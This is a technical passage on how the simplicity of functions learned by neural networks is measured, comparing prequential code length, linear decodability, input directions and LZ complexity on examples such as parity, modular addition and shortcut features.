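Each term in this sum is the extra length needed to encode a label because the network had not finished learning. If we plot the loss against the number of training examples, the sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. This area is small when the network learns the function quickly.

For example, suppose we send 128 two-class labels in five blocks. We do this once for labels that depend on an easy feature and once for labels that depend on a harder one:

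| Labels already sent | Labels in the block | Easy feature, bits per label | Easy feature, bits | Harder feature, bits per label | Harder feature, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 22.4 |
| 64 | 64 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| Total | 128 | | 35.2 | | 72.0 |

Suppose both networks reach a loss of 0.05 bits per label after training on all 128 examples. At that rate, encoding the labels would take 128 × 0.05 = 6.4 bits. Subtracting this from each total leaves 28.8 bits for the easy feature's model and 65.6 bits for the harder one's.

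The subtraction matters because labels still take bits to encode after the network has finished learning. Another 128 labels at 0.05 bits each would add 6.4 bits to the easy feature's total but none to its model. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that when the inputs do not fully determine the labels, the total code length grows without limit as the dataset grows. They propose adding up only the loss above a fixed level.

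The split between model and labels is an approximation. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) accepts it when prequential coding compresses the data and the model together well. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) justifies it by the symmetry of information, a theorem by which K(model) equals K(data and model) minus K(data given the model), up to small terms. The paper calls the resulting estimate useful rather than rigorous. The code lengths we can measure are upper limits on K(data and model) and K(data given the model), so their difference may be too high or too low.

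Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, point out that a prequential code encodes only labels, not weights. They prove that the area is still, on average, at least as large as the number of bits needed to specify the trained weights when we already know how often the training procedure produces each possible result on those inputs. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as we could infer from its weights and the inputs. This condition fails if the network fits the labels poorly, or if it memorises them so thoroughly that the weights almost reveal them. The theorem is also about weights, and the function they compute may have a much shorter description.

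In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the area and the gap between training and test error. This is partly expected, because the code scores each block before the network trains on it, so the area is a sum of errors on new examples, minus the training loss.

### Which final loss to subtract

Blier and Ollivier subtract the final network's loss on the labels it trained on. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the final network's loss on new examples. The results are similar if the network does equally well on both, but can differ greatly if it memorises the training labels.

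Suppose the 128 labels are coin flips. The network cannot predict any of them, so sending them takes about 128 bits. After training, it may have memorised them all and reached a training loss of zero. The first method then estimates the model's description length at about 128 bits. The loss on new examples is still at least 1 bit per label, so the second method gives zero or less. Both estimates are reasonable, because a function that reproduces 128 random labels does take about 128 bits to describe, but the network has learned nothing that applies to new examples. The test loss is therefore better for measuring how complex a feature is, and the training loss is better for measuring how much the network has stored in total.

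A low value may also mean that the network failed to learn. If the loss starts at 1 bit per label and stays there, the area is zero, as it would be for a trivially simple function. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) reports that the model part of the code was generally smallest for randomly initialised language models, because the probes could barely learn the features from them. Anyone reporting this measure should therefore also give the final loss.

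The estimate may be too high because the network trains badly on small samples. One of Blier and Ollivier's CIFAR-10 networks predicted new labels better than chance after 1,000 examples, but its total code became shorter than the uniform code only after 5,000. Large networks can overfit the first few blocks and make confident mistakes, which take many bits to encode. Blier and Ollivier reduced the number of bits by switching between models during the transmission, including copies of the same network trained for different lengths of time.

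### When the preferred feature changes

With a length for each model, we can predict which feature a learner will use if it minimises the total number of bits. For N training examples, a model with length L and a loss of ℓ bits per label costs L + Nℓ. An easy and a harder feature cost the same when

N = (L_hard − L_easy) / (ℓ_easy − ℓ_hard).

Suppose that in the real task the easy feature is less reliable, so encoding each label takes 0.3 more bits with it than with the harder feature. The harder feature's model is 65.6 − 28.8 = 36.8 bits longer, so the preferred feature changes from the easy one to the harder one at 36.8 / 0.3, or about 123 examples. With 50 examples, the harder feature would save only 15 bits on the labels, less than the 36.8 bits its model adds, but with 200 it would save 60.

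This calculation suggests why a network might ignore features it can learn. In Shah and colleagues' data, the linear coordinate was noisy for only a tenth of the examples, so a network relying on it could need as little as 0.1 bits to encode each label. If a network needs n examples to learn a slab coordinate and uses nearly 1 bit to encode each label until then, the slab's model is about n bits long. On this account, the network would prefer the slab only after about 10n examples. Shah and colleagues' training set may have been too small for the network to switch.

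### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested such predictions with handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST. The task is to decide whether a digit is 5 or higher. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, digits below 5 are green and the rest are red. In the second, the colours are reversed.

In their first scenario, three quarters of the images come from one environment, so colour alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The digit's shape predicts the label perfectly but is harder to learn. Encoding the labels with even the best predictor based on colour takes 0.81 bits per label, so a learner that minimises total bits should switch from colour to shape once it has enough examples.

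In the second scenario, the environments are equally common, which makes colour useless on its own. Marty and colleagues also flip 15% of the labels, so shape predicts the label correctly at most 85% of the time. The rightmost column of pixels contains a watermark, which is one of 50 random patterns specific to that image's environment. A network that memorises which patterns belong to which environment can work out what the colour means and predict every label. The theory predicts that networks will use shape with a moderate amount of data and the watermark with more.

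To estimate the length of each model, Marty and colleagues shuffled every other feature between images so that only one remained informative. They trained new networks on increasing amounts of this data and calculated the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. They then measured each model's loss on the original task and found the model with the lowest total description length for each dataset size N.

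Partly trained networks were also candidates. In the example above, stopping training on the harder feature after 64 labels gives a model that is only 33.6 bits long but still needs 0.3 bits to encode each label. A rough version of a complex feature may therefore become worthwhile before the finished version does.

To measure the switching point directly, Marty and colleagues trained networks on the original images and shuffled one feature at a time in the test set. They recorded the dataset size at which shuffling the new feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the old one. Across versions with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermark patterns, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The predicted values were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone doesn't show, because the correlation could be high even if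 every prediction were too low by the same factor.

The switching points also moved in the directions the theory predicts. When colour was less reliable, networks switched to shape sooner, and when shape was less reliable, they switched to the watermark sooner. With more watermark patterns to memorise, they switched later. (A figure caption in the paper has "earlier" for this last effect, but the text and the theory both imply "later".)

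The predictions were less accurate about how the switch happens. Each candidate model uses a separate set of features, so the theory predicts a sudden change, but the networks changed gradually and seemed to use both features near the switching point. Marty and colleagues note that real tasks usually have several interacting, partly predictive features, and may have no single dominant one. They used only toy images and a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units, because every point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch.

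### Scoring a probe in bits

The same code can score a probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used activations from a frozen language model, ELMo, as inputs and the parts of speech of about 950,000 words, such as noun or verb, as labels. They trained a probe on 0.1% of the data, used it to encode the next 0.1%, then retrained it on everything sent so far and continued with larger blocks.

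They compared this with a control task in which every word had a fixed, randomly chosen tag. On ELMo's first layer, which represents words without their context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, while the real ones took 173,000. The probe could memorise the random tags, but needed many more examples to learn them.

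Accuracy also depended more on the choice of probe than code length did. Voita and Titov tried ten combinations of probe depth and width on this layer. In eight of them, accuracy was no higher on the real task, but the code was shorter on the real task in all ten. When they repeated the main experiment with different random seeds, the two upper layers sometimes swapped order by accuracy, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

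Code length also shows a larger difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy does. In a second experiment, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the first layer with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy on the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the code length rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

We can therefore put decodability and description length on one scale. Code length measures how easily a linear probe can read a feature from frozen activations, or how easily the whole network can learn it from pixels, depending on which is the learner. Both code lengths count bits for the same labels, so the difference shows how much the frozen layers help or hinder. Code length can also distinguish two features that a probe reads with 100% accuracy, if one takes more examples to learn. However, Voita and Titov's probes had hidden layers, so their results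 do not measure linear decodability. Code length also depends on the size of the dataset, so a ranking of representations may change as the dataset grows.

The two measures use the same units but are not equivalent. On XOR labels, a linear probe on the raw input needs 1 bit for every label, so its model part is zero, whereas a network with a hidden layer has a model part of positive length.

### A length relative to the learner

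The sender and receiver already share the architecture, initial weights and training procedure, so the length of a prequential code measures only the information that must be added to them. K(f) also depends on a choice of programming language, but here the "language" is the network whose behaviour we want to explain. Donoway and colleagues point out that two training procedures can give different lengths for the same data and initial weights. In Blier and Ollivier's experiments, the code length for one architecture changed when they added data augmentation and normalised its activations. Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to shorten the description of complex features, because the network has already learned some of the structure those features depend on.

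Estimating description length this way can make an explanation circular. If we claim that a network prefers colour because colour has a short description, but we measured the description's length by how quickly the same network learns colour, we have said little more than that the network prefers what it learns quickly.

Part of Marty and colleagues' test avoids this problem. They measured how quickly networks learned each feature when no other feature was useful, then predicted which feature other networks would use when several were available. The definition of code length does not guarantee that these predictions will be correct. Learning colour might have prevented the networks from learning shape, or they might have switched from colour to shape at a very different dataset size than predicted. The formula for the switching point has no constant that could have been adjusted to hide such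 a failure.

The watermark results add some evidence that does not depend on the learner. The number of patterns is a property of the data, and any program that uses the watermark has to store which environment each pattern belongs to. More patterns therefore mean a longer program as well as slower learning, and the networks did switch later when there were more patterns.

The test does not show why colour has a shorter code length than shape for these networks. Explaining that would require a measure of complexity that does not come from the same learner, such as the number of patterns a program has to store, or LZ complexity when we can list the inputs. Code lengths from a very different architecture would be a weaker check, because the two architectures might share a bias.

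## Functions built to separate the measures

Paren expects the measures of simplicity to agree except on carefully constructed functions. Functions of seven bits are small enough for us to construct such cases and calculate their scores by hand. Mingard and colleagues proved that a network with two hidden layers of 40 units can compute any of these functions, so if a network of that size fails to learn one, lack of capacity is not the reason.

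### Five functions of seven bits

All 128 seven-bit inputs are equally likely. The single-bit function returns the last bit, and XOR is 1 when the last two bits differ. Majority is 1 when at least four bits are 1, and parity is 1 when the number of 1s is odd. For the random function, a coin flip decides each output. Both linear scores use the raw input.

| Function | Best linear threshold | Logistic regression | Fewest input directions | LZ pieces | LZ complexity |
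|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 100% | 100% | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10 | 70 |
| XOR of two bits | 75% | 50% | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| Parity of all seven | 65.6% | 50% | 1 | 13 | 91 |
| Random | at most about 81% | about 60% | 1 | just over 20 | about 150 |

A linear threshold outputs 1 when a weighted sum of the bits passes some value. For XOR, it can get at most three of the four combinations of the last two bits right for any setting of the other five, so its best accuracy is 75%. For parity, the best a linear threshold can do is 84 of the 128 inputs, which it achieves by answering "odd" when there are at most three 1s. The numbers of inputs with zero to seven 1s are 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1, so this rule is right for 7 + 35 odd inputs and 35 + 7 even ones.

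Logistic regression does worse on both XOR and parity because it minimizes a loss, not the number of errors. No single bit is correlated with either function, so the gradient of the loss is zero when all the weights are zero. The loss is convex, so this point is its minimum, and the regression gives every input a probability of 0.5. Reports that XOR is "75% linearly decodable" and that it is decodable only at chance can therefore both be correct.

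On the random function, logistic regression has eight adjustable parameters and gets about 60% of the labels right by luck. There are about 8.4 billion linear threshold functions on seven bits, and the best of them will almost never match more than 81% of a random labelling. Scoring a probe on its own training inputs may therefore make a random function look simpler than parity. On new inputs, the probe's accuracy on the random function would be 50%.

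Each function's LZ score comes from its string of 128 outputs. XOR gives 0110 repeated, which splits into four pieces, namely 0, 1, 10 and the whole rest of the string. Parity gives 0110100110010110…, the start of the Thue-Morse sequence, which begins with 0 and repeatedly doubles in length by adding a copy of itself with 0s and 1s exchanged. The parity string splits into 13 pieces, and the first six are 0, 1, 10, 100, 1100 and 1011.

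A program for parity only has to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd, so it is about as short as one for majority. The LZ algorithm can copy an earlier stretch but cannot swap the 0s and 1s in it, so it does not detect parity's rule and places parity nearer to the random function than to the single-bit function. The error matters less for longer strings. Each extra input bit doubles the length of parity's string but adds only two pieces. With 20 input bits, parity's string has 39 pieces, compared with about 50,000 for a random string of the same length.

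The probe and the LZ score disagree most clearly about majority and XOR. Majority is perfectly decodable, but its LZ complexity is 70, compared with 28 for XOR. The evidence from trained networks favours the probe's order, in which majority is simpler. Hermann and Lampinen's networks relied more on a linear feature than on a more predictive XOR feature. Peters, Deng and colleagues (*Trapped by simplicity*, 2026) trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads its input one step at a time). Both reliably learned the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40 from 2,000 noise-free examples, but had much more trouble with the parity of four bits out of 20. This evidence is indirect because neither study compares majority with XOR on seven bits.

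### One direction is always enough

The column for input directions contains only 1s because binary inputs make the count meaningless. The sum

s = 64x₁ + 32x₂ + 16x₃ + 8x₄ + 4x₅ + 2x₆ + x₇

has a different value, from 0 to 127, for each input. We can therefore write any function of seven bits as g(s), where g is a function of one number. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can compute g by bending its output at each whole number, so it needs only one input direction even for random labels.

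A network that computes a random function of s can also meet Morwani and colleagues' other two conditions. It meets the mixing condition because it ignores everything except s. To check the retraining condition, we remove the part of each input that lies along (64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1) and train a new model on what remains. This would make two inputs identical only if their difference were a multiple of that vector, which is impossible because the entries of the difference are all −1, 0 or 1. A flexible new model can therefore still tell all 128 inputs apart and learn every label.

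The number of times the output changes along the direction is more informative. As the number of 1s rises from 0 to 7, majority changes once and parity changes seven times. XOR changes twice as the sum of its two bits rises from 0 to 2. A random function changes about 64 times along s. But this number counts thresholds, which is close to Shah and colleagues' measure of simplicity and unrelated to rank.

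Shah and colleagues' slabs raise the same difficulty for non-binary inputs. A network that uses only a 5-slab coordinate depends on one direction, and the coordinates it ignores would also allow accurate classification. It therefore gets the same score for low-dimensional input dependence as a network that uses only the linear coordinate. That measure could not have predicted which coordinate the networks would use, but a linear probe and program length both could have.

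### Parity of all the bits

The parity of many bits has a short program and depends on only one direction in the input, the one that counts the 1s, but a linear probe on the raw input does no better than chance. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that a network with one hidden layer can compute parity exactly, using one more ReLU unit than there are bits and weights of moderate size. They also prove that if the initial weights are normally distributed and each step includes some random noise, the number of steps gradient descent needs to find these weights grows exponentially with the number of bits.

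This is because the gradient carries almost no information about parity. The update to a hidden unit depends on how strongly parity correlates with whether the unit is active. For a unit without a bias whose weights point in a random direction, Shoshani and Shamir prove that the squared correlation is on average less than 6·exp(−k/4), where k is the number of bits in the parity. For 100 bits, this bound is less than one in ten billion. For seven bits, it is about 1, which a squared correlation can never exceed anyway, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether a network can learn the parity in the table.

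The outcome also depends on the initial weights. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) trained networks with three hidden layers on the parity of 50 bits. The networks learned it when every initial weight was −1 or +1, multiplied by a common scale factor. Accuracy on new inputs fell as the experimenters added more normally distributed noise to those weights. The networks failed to learn the parity when some initial weights were set to zero, or when the weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2.

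Weights of −1 and +1 work because of a coincidence. If we write the input bits as −1 and +1 too, then each product wᵢxᵢ is also −1 or +1, and the sum that enters a hidden unit is

Σ wᵢxᵢ = d − 2 · (number of products equal to −1),

where d is the number of bits. The sum reveals whether the number of negative products is odd, which is the parity of the input, possibly reversed. Abbe and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer of such units makes parity linearly separable before any training of the hidden weights. With normally distributed weights, they prove that a two-layer network trained with a particular loss does no better than guessing after any practical number of steps.

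Linear decodability from the untrained hidden layer therefore predicts the difference between the two cases, while program length and the number of directions cannot, because the function is the same in both. The probe has to be tested on inputs it was not trained on, because with only seven bits, a few hundred random ReLU units will usually let a probe fit any labelling of all 128 inputs.

Other algorithms learn parity easily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that each noise-free example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. A computer can therefore find which bits matter by solving a system of equations. Parity is hard for methods that learn from averages over the data, such as gradient descent.

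A function can also be hard to learn without bad local minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a model made of small tensors arranged in a tree, which can represent parity exactly. No local minimum of the kind it considers blocks the way to the solution. But there is a half-trained state from which every downhill path has order at least n/2 for n bits, so the loss is almost flat at the start of each path.

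Peters and colleagues use a measure that does single out parity. A function's sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is 1 for the single bit, 2 for XOR, about 2.2 for majority, 3.5 for a typical random function and 7 for parity, the highest possible value. To test whether transformers favour low sensitivity, Peters and colleagues trained them on inputs with randomly flipped bits. They chose the target so that a much less sensitive function predicted the labels almost as well on the noisy inputs. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the loss also rewarded sensitivity, they could learn the target, but only if the reward was within a narrow range.

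### Sparse parity and staircases

In a sparse parity task, the label is the parity of k bits out of n, and the network must learn which k. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested this with two to four relevant bits out of 10, 20 or 30. They used 15 main architecture settings, including ordinary ReLU networks and single units with a wave-shaped activation. For every combination of setting, batch size, loss and type of initial weights, SGD solved the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs for at least one learning rate.

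Accuracy usually stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues show that the network was already making progress before the rise. The gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others, so the weights on the relevant bits gradually become larger than the rest.

This result is hard to explain with the prior P(f). According to Barak and colleagues, the probability that a randomly initialised network has even a moderate correlation with a sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. Finding the right function by drawing weights at random would take far more draws than SGD took steps. Training can therefore find a function even when its prior probability is very low.

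Description length does not predict training time either. To specify k of n input bits, a program needs about log₂ of the number of possible choices, which is 8.8 bits of description for two inputs out of 30 and 14.7 for four. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, conjecture that the number of training steps grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ when k is at least 2. For n = 30, this gives 30 steps for k = 2 and 27,000 for k = 4, apart from constants and logarithms, so about six more bits of description would make training about 900 times longer. A linear probe on the raw input cannot explain the difference, because its accuracy is at chance in both cases.

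The measure that Abbe and colleagues propose is the leap. We write the function as a sum of products of bits, each bit being −1 or +1, and put the products in the order that introduces new bits most gradually. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one product introduces. Compare

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The first function, called a staircase, has a leap of 1 because each of its products introduces one new bit. The network learns z₁ first, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. The second function is a single product that introduces four bits at once, so its leap is 4. Under the conjecture, with 100 input bits, the network needs about 100 training steps to learn the staircase and about a million to learn the single product.

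The staircase and z₁z₂z₃z₄ depend on the same four bits, and the staircase has the slightly longer program, so neither the number of bits nor program length predicts that the staircase will be so much easier to learn. A linear probe on the raw input does predict this, because it can use z₁ to explain a quarter of the staircase's variance but explains none of the variance of z₁z₂z₃z₄. The proof of the conjecture so far covers only certain functions of normally distributed inputs and a modified form of SGD, although simulations with binary inputs show the same stepwise learning.

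Paren used larger parities, in which half of the input bits determine the label. With 8,000 training examples, a fully connected network reliably learned parities with up to 16 input bits. With 80,000, it learned them with up to 22. Specifying the relevant bits takes 13.7 bits in the first case and 19.4 in the second, so again a small increase in description length took much more data. The prequential method would give a value in the thousands of bits if the network needs thousands of examples before it predicts well.

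Description length does help explain how the networks generalised. The 8,000 training examples cover about an eighth of the 65,536 possible 16-bit inputs. The networks could have memorised these labels and given arbitrary answers elsewhere. Instead, they got every test example right, although we would have expected chance accuracy from a probe on the raw input.

In another experiment, Paren gave networks one feature that always predicted the label and five smaller parities that were each right 60% of the time. When the smaller parities had four or six bits and the perfect feature had ten or more, networks trained on 8,000 examples had difficulty using the perfect feature, even though they fitted almost all the training labels.

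The same function and architecture can give different results depending on the training data, so no score that depends on the function alone can predict them. When trained for 10,000 steps, Paren's transformers did best with a set of 8,000 repeated examples. With new examples at every step, they failed on parities of 12 or more bits. On an 18-bit parity, training accuracy was 99.3% with 2,400 examples and 50.6% with 80,000, so the larger dataset had slowed learning.

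### Modular addition

In modular addition, the input is two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, where p is usually prime. The label is the remainder when we divide a + b by p. With p = 2, this is XOR. The network receives each number as a list of p digits, with a 1 in the position for its value and 0s elsewhere.

The program for adding a and b modulo p is very short for any p. One input direction is enough, because weighting the position for each value i by i gives a + b. A linear probe on the raw input does no better than chance, which is 0.9% accuracy for p = 113. The probe scores each class by adding one number for a and another for b, and when the data include every pair, the loss is lowest when all classes get the same probability.

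Trained networks learn a solution based on waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a set of weights for a network with one hidden layer. A hidden unit with frequency w receives

cos(2πwa/p + φ₁) + cos(2πwb/p + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are random shifts, and applies a ReLU. Its output weight for class c is cos(2πwc/p + φ₁ + φ₂). When we average over many units with different shifts, the score for class c is proportional to cos(2πw(c − a − b)/p), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

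Each frequency uses four input directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers. A network with this solution therefore depends on at least four directions, and on more if it uses several frequencies, even though one direction is enough to compute the function. The minimum number of directions is again a poor guide to how many the network uses.

Networks often fit the training pairs long before they predict new ones correctly, a delay called grokking. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) attributes this delay to the difference between the lazy and rich regimes. In the lazy regime, the network relies on its initial features and needs a constant fraction of all p² pairs to generalise. Networks outside this regime can generalise far better, and gradient descent with a penalty on large weights eventually finds them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that this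 penalty also removes the frequencies that the final solution does not need. The features available before training therefore predict the early failure, while the short program better predicts the later success.

Grokking can occur without a neural network. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found grokking in kernel machines that learn features from the average gradient outer product, the matrix that shows which input directions most affect the output. An explanation of grokking based on the size of a network's weights therefore cannot cover every case.

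To follow the change inside a network, *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) averages each hidden unit's output over all pairs with the same remainder and calculates the share of the variance that is left. The share is 1 if the hidden layer depends only on the remainder, and about 1/(p + 1) if its outputs are random. Unlike a probe's accuracy, it also falls when the layer contains a lot of irrelevant information.

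The preference for other functions over modular arithmetic can change with the architecture. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, found that large weights push untrained sine networks towards complex functions, as they do tanh networks. They report that choosing an architecture with this effect in mind can help a network learn modular arithmetic. Their measures of complexity include how rapidly the output varies with the input. Modular addition is complex by that measure, even though a short program can compute it.

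### Images scrambled with a short key

Suppose we encrypt every MNIST image with the same secret 128-bit key, using a cipher that treats the whole image as a single block. To classify an encrypted image, a program can decrypt it and then run the original classifier f. The new classifier g therefore satisfies

K(g) ≤ K(f) + 128 + K(cipher) + constant.

The program for the cipher might take a few thousand bits, but its length doesn't depend on the images. The total increase is small compared with the 199,000 bits needed to send the MNIST labels without a model.

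Encryption does, however, remove decodability. A linear probe will do no better than chance on new images, because changing one pixel of the original image changes about half the bits of the encrypted one, and without the key the encrypted images look like unrelated random strings. The number of input directions does not reflect this loss, because one direction can again distinguish all the images.

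A neural network should fail too. If it could classify new encrypted images better than chance, training it would be a practical way to distinguish the cipher's output from random strings, which a secure cipher makes impossible. This is an argument from cryptography, not an experimental result, and Paren lists cryptographic functions among the cases still to study. If the argument is right, linear decodability predicts the failure and K(g) does not.

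Prequential coding also predicts this result. The network never learns to predict the next block, so the code is no shorter than sending the labels without a model, although a far shorter description exists. This is the largest gap between K(f) and the estimate from learning speed, and it arises because the network cannot find the key.

Other ways of scrambling the images with a key of the same length have very different effects. If the key only determines a new order for the pixels, a linear probe is exactly as accurate as before, since we can reorder its weights in the same way. A fully connected network also learns as well as before if the initial weights for every pixel come from the same distribution. A convolutional network learns less well because it relies on neighbouring pixels.

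A cipher that encrypts 16 pixels at a time falls somewhere in between. It turns every all-black block into the same code, so a network could learn to recognise the empty parts of an image and guess the digit from their arrangement.

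## Why the measures usually agree

On the data that researchers normally use, which rarely includes long parities or encrypted images, a feature that a linear probe reads easily also tends to have a short program, and a network can use it with few input directions. This agreement will hold for any network if it is a matter of logic, but if it comes from the architecture or the optimiser, it may disappear with a different one. If it comes from the choice of datasets, we can learn little about networks from it.

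### Linear functions have short descriptions

A linear probe can compute a linear threshold function perfectly from the raw input, and the function depends on only one direction in the input space. It also has a short description, because there are relatively few such functions.

To count them for n bits, treat the n weights and the threshold as a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs defines a flat boundary in this space, with the settings that output 1 on one side and those that output 0 on the other. Two settings compute the same function if no boundary separates them. The number of functions is therefore the number of regions between the boundaries, which is at most

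2 · [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + … + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two bits, the formula gives 14, which is exactly right, because XOR and its reverse are the only two of the 16 functions that no linear threshold can compute. For seven bits, it gives about 190 billion. The exact count is 8,378,070,864, which is lower because many of the boundaries intersect in the same places.

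A program can specify a linear threshold function of 7 input bits by its position in a list of all 8,378,070,864 such functions. The position takes log₂(8,378,070,864) ≈ 33 bits, and the program also needs a fixed routine that generates the list. An arbitrary output table takes 128 bits. With 20 input bits, the formula implies that about 340 bits are enough for a linear threshold function, compared with 1,048,576 for an arbitrary table.

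The implication does not work in reverse, as XOR shows. Any function of two of the seven bits takes less than nine bits to specify, 4.4 to choose the pair and 4 for the outputs, whether or not it is linear. But functions with very short descriptions are much more likely to be linear than others. We can see this by counting the functions that depend on only a few of the seven bits:

| Number of bits the function depends on | Functions | Bits to specify one | Linear threshold functions | Share that are linear |
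|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 16 | 4.0 | 16 | 100% |
| At most 2 | 226 | 7.8 | 184 | 81% |
| At most 3 | 7,856 | 12.9 | 2,704 | 34% |
| At most 4 | 2,268,646 | 21.1 | 56,464 | 2.5% |
| Up to all 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 128 | 8,378,070,864 | about 1 in 4 × 10²⁸ |

All three measures also rate most functions as complex, because nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ output tables look random. They differ mostly on functions that follow a nonlinear rule.

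The argument is weaker for photographs because a linear classifier needs a weight for every input, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. At 8 bits per weight, a two-class linear classifier takes about 24,600 bits, almost half of the 50,000 bits needed to send a two-class label for every training image without a model. A nonlinear program that checks for a red patch anywhere in the image is far shorter.

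### The role of the architecture

An architecture can favour several kinds of simplicity at once. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for networks with two inputs and computed each network's output on a grid of 64 × 64 points. They scored the resulting function in three ways:

- Frequency: they wrote the function as a sum of waves and calculated Σₖ |f̃(k)| · ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|, where |f̃(k)| is the strength of the wave with frequency k. This is the average frequency, with more weight on stronger waves.
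- Polynomial order: they did the same with polynomials in place of waves.
- LZ complexity: they rounded the outputs to ten levels and counted the entries in the dictionary that the compression algorithm built.

The three scores were closely correlated. This makes sense because a function that changes slowly across the grid consists mostly of low-frequency waves and also has long runs of equal values, which compress well. But Teney and colleagues did not train linear probes or test projections of the input, and a network with two inputs can depend on at most two directions. Their result connects description length with smoothness but does not show how either relates to the other two measures.

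ReLU and similar activations, small weights, layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's activations to a fixed average and spread) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) all gave low scores. Other activations, greater depth and units that multiply activations together raised the scores, while width made no difference. But in ReLU networks, depth and weight size had little effect.

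Since nearly all the random ReLU networks had low complexity, much of the correlation probably comes from differences between architectures. Two measures can be correlated across architectures and still give different predictions about which of two functions a given network will learn.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies and learns only their strengths and shifts. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. When they trained it on some of the pixels of an image, it fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the rest looked random. Gradient descent alone was therefore not enough to produce a simple function.

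One experiment connects the complexity of untrained networks with a preference for a linear feature. Researchers placed a band of uniform brightness beside each MNIST digit and trained networks to predict a number proportional to the digit's value. The band's brightness varied with the same number, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. A linear probe could read the brightness directly from the pixels, while recognising the digit is harder.

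Teney and colleagues multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With tanh, sine and Gaussian activations, a larger constant raised the LZ complexity of the untrained network. Networks with a small constant relied on brightness, the linearly decodable feature. Networks learned the digit best with an intermediate constant and did worse with a larger one. A stronger bias toward compressible functions therefore accompanied a stronger bias toward the linearly decodable feature. But the constant also changes how the network trains, so we cannot attribute the whole effect to complexity.

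### Simple solutions are more common

If the functions that use a simple feature take up more of weight space, training is more likely to find one of them. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues tested this idea in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) using dSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background. In their training images, colour, shape, scale and orientation always changed together, so any one of them was enough to predict the label. They then tested the networks on images in which the four features varied independently.

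A fully connected network and a vision transformer relied almost entirely on colour. Their accuracy was close to 100% when colour determined the correct answer and about 33% (chance, with three classes) when another feature did. A ResNet-20 relied less exclusively on colour and also used scale, shape and orientation, in that order.

To estimate the Kolmogorov complexity of each feature, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn it with a training error below 1%. Colour took 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. None of the networks they tried could learn orientation, so it would take more than 273,000. The ResNet-20's preferences follow the same order, with colour first.

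The measures are less independent than they appear. The size of the smallest successful network depends on the learner, as a prequential code length does, and here the learner belongs to the same family as one of the networks whose preference the measure is meant to explain. The estimated size may also be large because gradient descent failed to find a smaller solution.

Scimeca and colleagues next estimated how common each kind of solution is. They trained a network to use one feature, moved its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the images in which all four features agreed. The further they could move the weights before the network stopped relying on the original feature, the wider they considered that feature's region of weight space. Colour had the widest region, followed by shape, scale and orientation. Shape and scale swap places when the features are ranked by estimated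 complexity.

They also found a path from a colour solution to an orientation solution along which the network kept fitting the training data. Networks on this path relied on colour until they were close to the orientation end. Both results suggest that colour solutions are more common, but a region's width is a very rough guide to its volume. With 270,000 weights, a region that is 1% wider in every direction has more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times the volume.

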